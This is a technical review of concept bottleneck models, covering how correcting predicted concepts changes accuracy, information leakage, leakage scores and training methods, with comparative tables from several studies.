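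*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) compared the same methods on more tasks. The table shows performance before any correction. Besides the familiar bird and face tasks, it includes a bird version with only 22 of the 112 attributes. In the digit tasks, the model receives images of 12 handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is at least 30, half the possible maximum. The concepts are the values of all 12 digits or of only eight, depending on the version. For the digit tasks, the table gives the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

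| Task | Independent | Sequential | Joint, probabilities | Joint, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 attributes | 60.3% | 53.4% | 75.0% | 78.2% |
| Birds, 22 attributes | 44.8% | 40.0% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| Faces, 6 attributes | 24.3% | 24.5% | 24.2% | 23.9% |
| Digit sums, 12 digits (AUC) | 87.7 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 86.1 |
| Digit sums, 8 digits (AUC) | 86.5 | 85.2 | 76.6 | 84.0 |

Before correction, joint training beats independent training by 15 to 18 points on the birds here, compared with 4 points in 2020. The image network is different, and the independent model's concepts were also less accurate. The independent model responds better to true concept values, but corrections have to close that gap before it can overtake the joint model. On the faces, the training method hardly matters before correction, and on the digits, independent training is the best of the four methods.

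Before correction, sequential training does worse than independent training in four of the five rows, although it should do better because its label predictor learned from predicted values. One possible reason is that those predictions were made on the training photographs. A large network can almost memorise the attributes of about 5,000 photographs, so its predictions on them are much better than on new ones. The label predictor then learns from values that match neither the test predictions nor the true concepts. None of the studies tested this explanation.

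All these comparisons date from 2020 to 2023 and use image networks such as Inception-v3 and ResNet-34. The gap between the methods might be smaller with newer networks, because their concept predictions may be closer to the true values.

### When joint training neglects the concepts

As a control, Koh and colleagues also trained a joint knee model with the concept weight lowered from 1 to 0.01, which put far more emphasis on the grade than on the findings. This model's predicted findings matched the true ones less well, and replacing them with true values made its predicted grades slightly worse.

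A weight of 0.01 was also their normal setting for the birds, so the number alone doesn't show whether a model neglects its concepts. Their training formula adds up the errors on all concepts. At 0.01 each, the 112 bird attributes have a combined weight of 1.12 relative to the label, while the ten knee findings have only 0.1, compared with 10 at the normal knee setting. The two tasks also measure error in different units, so their weights are even harder to compare. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues averaged the concept errors of their new model instead of adding them, so their bird weight of 5 amounts to about 0.045 per attribute.

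A 2025 study by Parisini and colleagues supports the explanation for the control model. They trained models on an artificial task with two concepts, where the label is positive if at least one concept is present. At a concept weight of 0.01, the predicted values of the first concept followed the label more closely than the concept itself. At a weight of 1, they still carried some information about the label and the other concept, but less. Correcting such a value replaces information about the label with the true value of the concept, which the label predictor never learned to use.

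A low concept weight can improve accuracy before correction. Koh and colleagues required models to predict concepts accurately, which ruled out the control model, but their joint bird model met this requirement and still did not gain from correction. Plotting the intervention curve on held-out data is a more direct check for this gain than measuring concept accuracy or accuracy before correction.

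### The label predictor's shape

The training method doesn't explain every difference. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why correction recovered less on the knee X-rays with a linear label predictor than with a nonlinear one, although the errors before correction were similar. In the sequential and independent versions, the concept predictor is the same with either label predictor because it is trained without using the label, so the difference must come from the label predictor. The difference also can't come from the mismatch alone, because the independent model's linear label predictor also learned from true concept values.

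Two label predictors can be equally accurate before correction and differ afterwards. Suppose the label is 1 only if two concepts are both present, each concept is independently present half the time, and the concept predictor cannot detect either, so it outputs 0.5 for both. A label predictor with several layers can learn the exact rule, $c_1 c_2$. The best linear rule is $0.5c_1 + 0.5c_2 - 0.25$. Before correction, both rules output 0.25 for every input, so both have a root-mean-square error of 0.43. Their outputs still match after a person corrects one concept. After both concepts are corrected, the exact rule makes no errors and the linear rule is always off by 0.25.

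Something similar could happen on the knee X-rays if the findings interact, as suggested earlier. Uncertain predictions would then hide the difference between the two label predictors, and correction would reveal it. Fitting both predictors to the true findings and comparing their errors would test this.

Parisini and colleagues list a label predictor too simple to express the true rule among the main causes of leakage, which is another reason to avoid one. In joint training, the concept predictor can make up for a poor rule by adding extra information to its outputs, and correcting a concept then removes that information. This may apply to the joint knee model, but not to the independent one, whose concept predictor never adapts to the label predictor.

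In the digit task, the label is whether the digits add up to at least 30, and a linear layer can compute that sum from the true digit values. Yet Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in 2023 that plain bottleneck models reached high accuracy only with a label predictor of several layers. This finding concerns accuracy before correction, so it doesn't settle the knee question, but it suggests that the label predictor's architecture affects how well a model handles imperfect concepts.

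Researchers have had few chances to replicate the knee comparison and the linear-layer result, because few later papers use the knee data. Both should count as results of a single 2020 experiment until someone confirms them on other data.

### Random corrections during training

A model can also learn from a mixture of predicted and true values. In the concept embedding models of 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this by correcting concepts at random during training. Let $\hat{\mathbf c}_i^+$ and $\hat{\mathbf c}_i^-$ be a concept's "present" and "absent" vectors and $\hat p_i$ its predicted probability. During training, the true value $c_i$ replaces that probability with a set chance $r$:

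$$\hat{\mathbf c}_i = \begin{cases} c_i\,\hat{\mathbf c}_i^+ + (1-c_i)\,\hat{\mathbf c}_i^- & \text{with probability } r \\ \hat p_i\,\hat{\mathbf c}_i^+ + (1-\hat p_i)\,\hat{\mathbf c}_i^- & \text{with probability } 1-r \end{cases}$$

Training used $r = 0.25$, so a face with six concepts had 1.5 of them corrected on average, and only about one face in 4,100 had all six corrected. The label predictor was therefore trained on many partial corrections but almost no full ones.

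The invented sum from the start of this section shows why a mixture can help. If training replaces $\hat c_2$ with its true value a quarter of the time, the noise in the input shrinks and the best weight rises from 0.5 to $1/1.75$, or 0.57. The typical error after correction falls from 0.50 to 0.43, while the error before correction rises only slightly, from 0.707 to 0.714.

The real bird models showed the same pattern when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied $r$. Higher values slightly lowered accuracy before correction but made corrections much more effective, with the benefit levelling off at around 0.25. The method adds almost no training time because it only needs a random choice for each concept.

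The embedding model gained much less from correction when it was trained without random corrections. When trained with them, it also outperformed the plain models on the face images once the oracle had set a large share of the concepts. These results appear in plots, with no numerical differences given.

Plain soft-concept models didn't benefit in the same way, probably because their corrected value is a fixed 0 or 1, and the label error can't pass through it to the concept predictor. In an embedding model, the label error can still adjust the vector that the correction selects, so the network learns to make that vector useful.

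As $r$ approaches 1 in a plain model, the label predictor receives almost only true values, so the method resembles independent training. That suits the birds, whose attributes determine the species. When important concepts are missing, as on the faces, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that random replacement acts like dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. It would teach the label predictor to rely less on any single concept, so correcting one would have less effect.

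### More practice with corrections

Training with random corrections has two limits, according to the 2023 study by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. It penalises a wrong label equally whether the model has received one corrected concept or many, so it does not specifically encourage the model to improve as corrections accumulate. It also treats every concept as equally likely to need correction. The researchers instead train a model on sequences of corrections, teach it to select concepts for correction, and penalise a wrong label more heavily at the end of a sequence.

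Before correction, the new model was about as accurate as the standard embedding model on the birds and more accurate on the faces:

| Task | Standard embedding model | Model with more practice |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 attributes | 79.0% | 78.0% |
| Birds, 22 attributes | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| Faces | 31.0% | 38.1% |

With corrections in random order, the new model overtook every other model in the comparison. On the birds and faces, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report an improvement of about 10% after the oracle had corrected about a quarter of the concepts. The standard model had already been trained with random corrections at $r = 0.25$, so the result measures the benefit of practice beyond that.

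The standard model had an unfair advantage. Its concepts were corrected in an order chosen using the right label, so that each correction raised that label's probability the most. Even so, after many corrections it was less accurate than the new model was with concepts chosen at random. Part of the new model's benefit came from which concepts it practised on, since a version that practised on random sequences gained noticeably less than one that learned which concepts to choose.

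The amount of practice also mattered. On the bird data, the new model improved more slowly with correction if it practised on only one further correction at a time, or if training had already corrected 75% of the concepts before each sequence began. The researchers think the model saw too few useful sequences in both cases. With every setting they tried, the new model still overtook the standard embedding model within about 12 corrected groups of attributes.

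Giving a model more practice on corrections during training has drawbacks. A pass through the bird training data took 65 seconds instead of 41. The researchers also warn that a model that responds more strongly to corrections responds more strongly to wrong ones, including those made wrong on purpose. They detected more leakage in this model's concepts than in those of standard embedding models. Parisini and colleagues also identified a form of leakage that arises in models that practise on corrections.

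The method worked much less well on plain bottleneck models. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried it on joint models with the reduced list of 22 bird attributes. Models that passed on logits became more accurate than ordinary ones after many corrections, but their results varied widely between runs, especially after few corrections. Models that passed on probabilities did not improve, and the extra training terms could make them worse.

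## Do models with hard or soft concepts gain more from correction?

Models with hard concepts usually gain more from full correction, mainly because they tend to start with lower accuracy than models with soft or logit concepts. Part of the soft and logit models' initial lead can come from information leakage, and correction overwrites the leaked information. A soft model can therefore lose accuracy partway through correction, or end up less accurate than it was at the start.

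### Two species with the same black wings

Leakage can occur with a single concept. Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common bird species that both have black wings. The concept predictor gives "black wing" a probability of 0.70 for every bird of the first species and 0.95 for every bird of the second, perhaps because the second has glossier plumage or because the network also responds to beak shape. All the predictions are above 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100%. A label predictor that separates the species at 0.825 also classifies every bird correctly. But the true value of the concept is 1 for both species and can't distinguish them, so the label predictor is using information leaked through the difference between 0.70 and 0.95.

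A person who checks the wings enters 1 for every bird. Every value is now above 0.825, so the model assigns all the birds to the second species. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though neither the person nor the concept predictor has made a mistake.

The size of the loss depends on how the model encodes the concept:

| What the label predictor receives | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
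|---|---|---|
| Probability (0.70 or 0.95) | 100% | 50% |
| Logit (0.85 or 2.94) | 100% | 50% |
| Five random draws of 0 or 1, predictions averaged | 80% | 50% |
| Rounded value (always 1) | 50% | 50% |

The percentile rule replaces every logit with 2.94, so using logits works no better than using probabilities. In the hard model, rounding removes the difference before the concepts reach the label predictor, so its label predictions are at chance even before correction and have no accuracy above chance to lose.

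The third row is the sampling compromise that Shin and colleagues tested. Suppose the label predictor learned from such draws. A 1 is then weak evidence for the second species, with a probability of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or 58%, while a 0 is strong evidence for the first, with a probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. The average of the five predictions favours the second species only if all five draws are 1. That happens for 77% of birds of the second species ($0.95^5$) and 17% of the first ($0.70^5$), so the model classifies about 80% of the birds correctly. Parisini and colleagues make the more general point that sampled concepts still leak if the label predictor trains together with the concept predictor or after it, unless the model also applies a hard threshold.

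### Why hard models start lower

A graded value can also help without leaking anything. Suppose one species has two attributes that another lacks, and for a photograph of the species without them the model outputs 0.55 and 0.05. If the species are equally common and the two predictions are independent pieces of evidence, the odds that the bird has both attributes are

$$\frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.064$$

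which is a probability of about 6%. A soft model can name the right species with confidence. Rounding gives 1 and 0, which fits both species equally well, so a hard model has to guess. The numbers 0.55 and 0.05 express only how likely each attribute is, so the soft model's advantage here is legitimate. A person can remove it with one correction, because changing the doubtful 0.55 to 0 also gives the hard model the right answer.

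### The curves side by side

In the 2020 bird experiments, Koh and colleagues' joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds when it passed on concept logits and 22.4% when it passed on probabilities, but the version with probabilities responded better to correction. Logits leave more room for extra information because they keep confident predictions further apart. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by only 0.04, while their logits differ by 1.65. However, the two versions differ in their correction values as well as in what they pass on, because the oracle enters exact zeros and ones in the probability model and percentile values in the logit model.

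Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' 2023 figures for joint models fit the same explanation. Before correction, logits were 3 points more accurate than probabilities with all 112 bird attributes, and 9 points more accurate with only 22. Leakage would widen the gap in this way, since the logits can carry some of the information the missing attributes would have supplied.

In 2023, Shin and colleagues varied the form of the concepts given to the label predictor at test time. Hard and sampled concepts started with a higher error than soft ones, and the gap closed as the oracle corrected more concepts. It closed much faster when the oracle began with the most uncertain concepts than when it chose at random, and the pattern held across their datasets and training methods. Correcting uncertain concepts first may close the gap faster because rounding changes them the most. It changes a prediction of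 0.55 by 0.45 but a prediction of 0.98 by only 0.02. After full correction, all the versions receive the same zeros and ones, so they must have the same error if they share a label predictor.

The gap between hard and soft models can shrink because the soft model gets worse, even if the hard model doesn't improve. This may have happened on the skin-disease images, where correction raised the error of the sequential and joint models.

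Galliamov and colleagues plotted newer curves for birds and animals in 2026, correcting random groups of concepts and averaging over five repetitions. The table shows the accuracy of some of their models before any correction.

| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, independent training | 64.4% | 83.6% |
| Soft concepts, independent training | 63.9% | 85.2% |
| Hard concepts, joint training | 65.0% | 85.3% |
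| Soft concepts, joint training | 70.8% | 87.6% |

The accuracy of the soft joint models dipped markedly in the middle of the curve. The hard models reached high accuracy once the oracle had corrected a large share of the groups, but they improved slowly over the first few, especially on the animals. Their high accuracy after many corrections is therefore of little use to someone who will correct only two or three groups.

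The starting figures suggest that some of the soft model's lead on the birds may come from leakage. The lead is almost 6 points in joint training and disappears in independent training. If it came only from legitimate uncertainty, it should appear in both. Leakage develops in joint training because the label error can also reshape the concept predictions. On the animals, soft concepts lead by about 2 points under both methods.

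These comparisons have weaknesses. Galliamov and colleagues took the figures for the unmodified models from the original papers, after checking that their own reruns came close. They used a schedule of 100 passes through the training data. When they trained the soft joint bird model for 1,000 passes instead, its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 79.5%, about the level Koh and colleagues reported in 2020. Their appendix describes all the trained models as using soft concepts, so it is unclear how they produced the hard versions.

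### How much accuracy leakage costs

Comparing curves by eye doesn't separate leakage from a poor label predictor. Parisini and colleagues instead use the endpoint comparison described at the start, written as a score:

$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{full}}$$

Here $A_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy of the newly trained label predictor and $A_{\text{full}}$ is the accuracy of the fully corrected model. A score of 0 means the model uses true concepts as well as its type of label predictor can.

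They then used three artificial tasks to look for pairs of models that seem equally good before correction. In the first, the input is seven numbers and the label is positive if at least two of three concepts are present. The other two use drawings of simple shapes, one with five concepts and eight labels and the other with six concepts and twelve labels. A new label predictor reached 100% accuracy on the true concepts in all three tasks, so the accuracy after full correction is 100% minus the loss.

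| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy before correction | Score $S_{\text{int}}$ | Label accuracy after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three concepts | soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three concepts | logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 | 70% |
| Flat shapes | logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 | 100% |
| Flat shapes | logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 | 86% |
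| Solid shapes | soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 100% |
| Solid shapes | soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 | 33% |

The two models for solid shapes have the same accuracy on new images because both predict every concept and every label correctly. After full correction, one still gets every label right, but the other gets two thirds of them wrong. Only the first pair of models compares soft concepts with logits. The other two pairs compare concept weights within one encoding. Each pair consists of single models that Parisini and colleagues chose because they contrast.

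The score can't show whether hard models are better, because it is 0 for them by construction. Their label predictor is already trained on true concepts, so it is the same as the reference.

A loss at full correction doesn't always come from leakage either. Parisini and colleagues treat a falling curve as proof of leakage, though they note that a good curve doesn't prove its absence. In the invented example from the previous section, sequential training gave a noisy concept half its proper weight. The predicted value was only the true value plus random error, yet after full correction the model still made errors that a new label predictor would have avoided.

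### Two leakage scores

To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares how much the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the label. Let $R(u) = I(u; y)/H(y)$ be the share of the label's total uncertainty, its entropy $H(y)$, that a quantity $u$ removes. For concept $i$ the score is

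$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\{R(\hat c_i) - R(c_i),\ 0\}$$

Each concept's score runs from 0 to 1, and the model's score is the average over its concepts. The black-wing concept scores 1 because its predicted value reveals the species completely and its true value reveals nothing about the species.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. It uses $Q(u, v) = I(u; v)/\sqrt{H(u)\,H(v)}$, the information that two quantities share, scaled by their entropies:

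$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{Q(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - Q(c_i, c_j),\ 0\}$$

The baselines matter because true concepts usually give some information about the label. Suppose the label is positive if at least one of two unrelated concepts is present, and each is present half the time. The label's entropy is 0.81 bits, and each true concept gives 0.31 bits of information about it, or 38%. If joint training made both predicted concepts copies of the label, each would give 100%, so the CTL score would be 0.62. The two predictions would also be identical although the true concepts are unrelated, so the ICL score would be 1.

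Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit models with a wide range of concept weights and measured the correlation (1 is a perfect linear relationship) between each score and the accuracy lost at full correction. They also tested an older measure, the oracle impurity score (OIS), which trains small networks to predict one concept from the model's representation of another.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
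|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10K) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Six artificial datasets | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 0.27 to 0.82 |

HAM10K contains images of skin lesions, which the models classify as benign or malignant from 18 concepts. The squared correlations show that the CTL score accounts for about half of the variation between models on the birds and a quarter on the skin lesions, so it is a useful warning on the birds but a rough one on the skin lesions. Some of the correlation may also come from the concept weight, since a low weight both raises leakage and reduces how well the model learns the true concepts.

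Raising the concept weight λ lowered both scores, but neither reached zero, and the minimum was higher for logits than for soft concepts. At low weights, the two encodings leaked about equally. On the three-concept task, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% label accuracy at each of the very high weights 10, 20 and 50. On the solid shapes, leakage in soft models rose again at high weights, to well above its minimum.

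Leaving out concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear label predictor for a nonlinear rule increased it in 7 of 9. A hard model can't compensate through leakage, so a missing concept lowers its accuracy instead. A label predictor trained on true values reached 83.6% accuracy with 22 of the 112 bird attributes and 84.0% with 10 of the 18 skin concepts.

### Concept embeddings break the pattern

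Plain models with less leakage generally have better correction curves. Parisini and colleagues warn that this doesn't hold for concept embedding models, which can respond better to correction when they leak more. The vector that a correction selects still comes from the image, so leaked information about the label can survive the correction, and a model that leaks heavily can still have an $S_{\text{int}}$ of 0.

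Training with random corrections can add to this. Because a correction always selects the vector that matches the concept's true value, the network can lower its training error by putting more information about the label into that vector than into the other one. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on the birds and the three-concept task, most strongly with a high concept weight and frequent random corrections, but not on the two shape tasks or the skin lesions. It may help explain why embedding models gain so much from corrections when they were trained with them, and only a little when they weren't.

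Raising the concept weight in the embedding models made each vector more predictive of its own concept but also of the others, so it doesn't solve the problem. A good intervention curve for an embedding model is therefore evidence that correction improves its accuracy, but not that its decisions rest on the named concepts.

### Hard concepts that depend on one another

An ordinary hard model loses accuracy partly because it rounds each concept separately. In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed a hard autoregressive model, which predicts concepts one after another and uses the earlier ones to predict the later ones:

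$$p(c_1, \dots, c_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(c_i \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

Correcting one concept therefore also changes the predictions for later ones, much as in Marcou and colleagues' model. The label predictor still receives only zeros and ones.

In Galliamov and colleagues' comparison, the autoregressive model identified 76.1% of the birds before correction, against 65.0% for the hard joint model and 70.8% for the soft one. Some of this lead may come from its longer training of 200 passes through the data. The autoregressive model was also slightly ahead of both on the animals, at 88.4%.

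### Penalties against leakage

Rounding is a blunt way to limit information. Galliamov and colleagues instead add a penalty to training, based on the information bottleneck, an older idea about keeping only the part of an input that helps to predict a target. Their training maximises

$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C)$$

where $X$ is the image, $Z$ the image network's internal output, $C$ the predicted concepts and $Y$ the label. The first two terms reward concepts that follow the network's output and predict the label. The last term penalises information about the image, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The network predicts a mean and a spread for each concept's logit and adds random noise according to the spread. With enough noise, the label predictor can no longer reliably separate the logits 0.85 and 2.94 in the black-wing example.

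The penalty raised the soft joint model's accuracy before correction from 70.8% to 72.7% on the birds. Galliamov and colleagues report that accuracy then rose steadily with each corrected group, without the dip. The penalty also raised the average accuracy over the whole curve from 54.4% to 65.6% on the birds and from 84.8% to 91.5% on the animals. When they replaced 64 of the bird concepts with random ones, the penalty no longer helped, and the average was 30.5% with it and 32.1% without it.

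The two sets of bird figures are inconsistent. A curve that starts at 72.7% and only rises can't average 65.6%, so the averages may come from differently trained models. It is also unclear whether reduced leakage explains the improvement. Galliamov and colleagues measured more information about the image in the penalised bird model than in the plain one, the opposite of what the penalty should produce. They suggest that the plain model discards useful detail along with the rest. The strength of the penalty hardly mattered, with bird accuracy between 72.2% and 72.9% for every $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.90, so the added noise may explain part of the improvement. Testing the noisy layer with $\beta = 0$ would separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty.

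Their evidence for lower leakage comes from the oracle impurity score and a related measure, both of which Parisini and colleagues criticise. On the bird data, the penalised soft model scored 2.0 and the hard independent model 3.8, where lower should mean less leakage. But a hard independent model can't leak by Parisini and colleagues' definition, so the score must also measure something other than leakage.

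Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't stop the unit from carrying anything else, so in principle a single unit could encode the whole image. Their remedy pulls each concept's score towards a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With their settings, the penalty for a score $s$ and a target $t$ works out to

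$$\frac{(s - t)^2}{2}$$

In the black-wing example, the penalty is 2.3 for the first species, whose logit is 0.85, and almost 0 for the second, whose logit is 2.94. Training therefore pushes the first logit towards 3 until the gap closes. A correction sets the logit to 3 or −3, close to the values the label predictor received in training, so it doesn't need a percentile rule.

One of their tests shows how much a plain model can leak. The label is which of four shapes a drawn object has, but the concepts describe only its colour and size. The table shows accuracy before correction on this task, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and on the birds with twelve groups of attributes.

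| Model | Drawn shapes | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, logits | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard autoregressive | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| Fixed targets, low penalty | 100.0% | 72.4% | 78.3% |
| Fixed targets, medium penalty | 32.2% | 70.8% | 77.4% |
| Fixed targets, high penalty | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

The plain model classifies every shape correctly, even though its bottleneck has no concept for shape. The autoregressive model, which passes on only zeros and ones, is barely better than random guessing at 25%.

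Almudévar and colleagues then corrected concepts on CIFAR-10, the birds and the animals, both at random and in order of uncertainty. The plain model's error could rise as they corrected more concepts. The autoregressive model reduced this problem, and the models with fixed targets did best at low and medium penalties, especially before every concept had been corrected. On the animals, all the models performed almost identically.

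The model with the low penalty still leaked, since it also named every drawn shape. On CIFAR-10, it retained nearly as much information about withheld attributes as the plain model, removing 18.0% of the uncertainty about them compared with the plain model's 18.5%. Its better response to correction may therefore come more from entering values that the label predictor has already learned to use than from removing leakage, some of which other researchers argue is harmless.

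## How can replacing a wrong concept with the right one lower accuracy?

Correcting a concept can lower accuracy because it discards any other information that the concept predictor passed on through that value, which the label predictor may have depended on. A correction can also remove an error that was offsetting another one, or create a combination of values that the label predictor never received in training. Researchers have recorded accuracy losses on photographs of skin, drawings of robots, and images of birds.

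### Skin photographs

SkinCon contains 3,230 photographs of skin disease on which experts marked 48 features, such as plaques. Shin and colleagues used 22 of these features. Correction raised the error of their sequential and joint models and lowered that of their independently trained models, though only to about 29%. The researchers suspect that the short concept list is part of the cause, since leakage can make up for missing features until a correction overwrites it.

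One test of this explanation is whether the joint model's error before correction is lower than true concepts allow. The independent label predictor learned from true values, so its 29% error is a rough estimate of the lowest error that the 22 features permit. A joint model that starts below that limit must lose accuracy from full correction, while an independent model that starts above it can gain. The joint model's low starting error fits this explanation, but Shin and colleagues show it only in a plot.

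The ceiling explains the sequential model's loss less well. Its concept predictor is trained without the labels, so information about the diagnosis can get into its outputs only by accident. If that model started above 29% error, its loss must come from a label predictor that works better on predicted concept values than on true ones. The ceiling also applies only after full correction, so it can't explain why the error rose after the first few corrections. Comparing each model's starting error with the error of a new label predictor trained on the true features would show how much of the loss the ceiling accounts for.

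### Robots with a rare type

The robot task of Skirzyński and colleagues removes the doubt about missing concepts, because its labelling rule is known. One version imitates medical tasks in which the condition of interest is rare. The label depends on three listed concepts:

$$\text{score} = 5m + 8p - 5k + 2$$

Here $m$, $p$ and $k$ are 1 if the robot has a closed mouth, pointy feet and knees respectively, and 0 otherwise. The score is negative only for robots with an open mouth, flat feet and knees. These robots, one in eight, are Drents, and the rest are Glorps. A model that always answers "Glorp" is therefore right for 87.5% of robots but misses every Drent.

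The helper corrects a robot only when a correction is likely to change its label. For a set of concepts $S$, Skirzyński and colleagues compute

$$\text{resp}(S) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid S)\; \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y \neq \hat y^{a}\big]$$

where $a$ runs over the possible values of those concepts, $p(a \mid S)$ is the probability that the model gives to those values, and $\hat y^{a}$ is the label it would predict after the helper entered them. The helper steps in when the highest such score exceeds 0.2. If a model gives knees a probability of 50%, and only the answer "knees" would flip the label, the score is 0.5 and the helper checks the knees.

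The table shows average accuracy over four training runs, with a helper who always enters the true value. In the last column, the helper corrects every concept on the chosen robots.

| Model | Before correction | At most 1 concept | At most 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Concept embeddings | 86.4% | 93.2% | 93.3% | 95.9% |
| Probabilistic | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% | 91.6% |
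| Energy-based | 86.9% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 93.7% |

One correction raises the plain model's accuracy by 11.3 points, about what the rule predicts. Knees decide the label only for the quarter of robots with an open mouth and flat feet. A model that guessed at knees and got everything else right would mislabel half of these, or 12.5% of all robots, and one correction would fix each mistake.

The probabilistic model represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors instead of one number. A correction replaces the distribution computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training fits these two vectors to the concept detector, which does no better than chance on two of the three concepts that decide the label. For those two concepts, there is no visible difference to learn from, so the "present" and "absent" vectors end up nearly identical. Whether a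 helper enters "knees" or "no knees", the label predictor therefore receives almost the same input and predicts "Glorp".

The embedding model also replaces a blend with a "present" or "absent" vector, yet it gains 6.8 points from one correction. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the difference to the label error, which changes the embedding model's vectors during training. The vectors therefore move apart if that helps to identify the robot, even when the detector can't recognise the concept. Both models were trained with random corrections, with a 25% chance of correcting each concept. This training is evidently not enough if the label error can't change the vectors that a correction inserts.

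Another version of the task used the balanced rule described earlier, but with six specific foot shapes in place of "pointy or flat". The probabilistic model's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.7% after at most one correction and to 83.3% after at most three, then returned to 86.1% when the helper corrected everything. The corrections had removed the image's information about the concept and added almost none.

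### A model that changes its method when someone corrects it

The energy-based model lost 3.5 points of accuracy after it was given the true value of one concept. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in how the model predicts the label. The model encodes the image once and uses that encoding to detect the concepts, to predict the label directly from the image, and to help predict the label from the concepts. It uses the direct prediction until someone corrects a concept, then switches to the prediction from the concepts, most of which are still its own predictions.

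Before a correction, the direct route from image to label has a weight of 1 and the route from concepts to label has a weight of 0.01. Afterwards, the weights are 0 and 3. Correcting even one concept therefore removes all the information about the label that the model was getting directly from the image, and accuracy recovers only when the helper has supplied enough concepts to make up for the loss.

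The fall is probably real despite the small number of runs, since the standard errors are only 0.6 and 0.7 points. It also appeared under the balanced rule over ten runs, where accuracy fell from 87.3% with no corrections to 85.0% after at most one and 85.4% after at most three, then rose to 91.0% after all corrections.

### The cost of the replacement itself

Skirzyński and colleagues separated the effect of entering a true value from the effect of overwriting the model's probability. They first replaced each model's concept probabilities with its own answers, entering "present" for a probability of 0.6, for example, and "absent" for 0.4. This changes none of the model's answers about the concepts, so any fall in accuracy comes from overwriting the probabilities. They then repeated the test on the same robots with true values.

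The table shows the change in accuracy on the corrected robots under the balanced rule, averaged over the three limits on the number of corrections.

| Model | Own answers entered | True values entered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0 | +25.4 | 25.4 |
| Concept embeddings | −16.4 | +18.0 | 34.4 |
| Probabilistic | −15.3 | +3.2 | 18.5 |
| Energy-based | −11.2 | −1.6 | 9.6 |

The plain model loses nothing because it already passes on zeros and ones. The other three lose between 11 and 16 points when the helper confirms what they had predicted. True values give higher accuracy than these confirmed predictions in every row, but in the energy-based model the gain is smaller than the loss from the replacement itself.

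Leakage probably explains only part of that loss of accuracy. The helper picks robots whose labels are uncertain, and these robots tend to have uncertain concepts too, so rounding those concepts also discards legitimate uncertainty.

### Concepts that a machine labelled

Correction lowered accuracy most when software had supplied the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues built three such sets for the robots. In the first, CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image, labelled concepts that a person could have listed. In the second, a language model wrote the concepts. The third used single words that CLIP had ranked. The plain model here was label-free, meaning that it scored each concept by how well its name matched the image. Under the balanced rule, correcting every concept on the chosen robots lowered this model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6% on the first set, from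 72.7% to 64.1% on the second and from 74.2% to 68.4% on the third.

On the two sets with machine-written concepts, entering the true values lowered accuracy on the corrected robots by exactly as much as entering the model's own answers, 7.8 points on one set and 5.2 on the other. The true values did not help the label predictor because it had been using the exact size of each score, and entering any value erased that information.

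The same pattern appeared on two real datasets. Derm7pt contains close-up images of skin lesions, each with seven clinician-annotated concepts and a melanoma label. The bird test used the first 25 species and all 312 attributes as crowdworkers marked them on each photograph, without majority voting. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a plain model trained on people's annotations with a label-free model on both datasets.

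| Data and model | Before correction | At most 1 concept | A few more | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, people's labels | 69.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% (2) | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions, label-free | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.0% (2) | 68.8% |
| Birds, people's labels | 39.6% | 43.6% | 42.5% (10) | 70.6% |
| Birds, label-free | 84.8% | 83.6% | 83.3% (10) | 44.5% |

On the lesions, the label-free model lost almost 10 points of accuracy after the first two corrections and regained most of them with the rest. On the birds, it lost 1.5 points over the first ten corrections and nearly 39 more over the rest, so a test that stopped at ten would have found almost no harm. The bird results come from one training run, while the lesion results average three to five.

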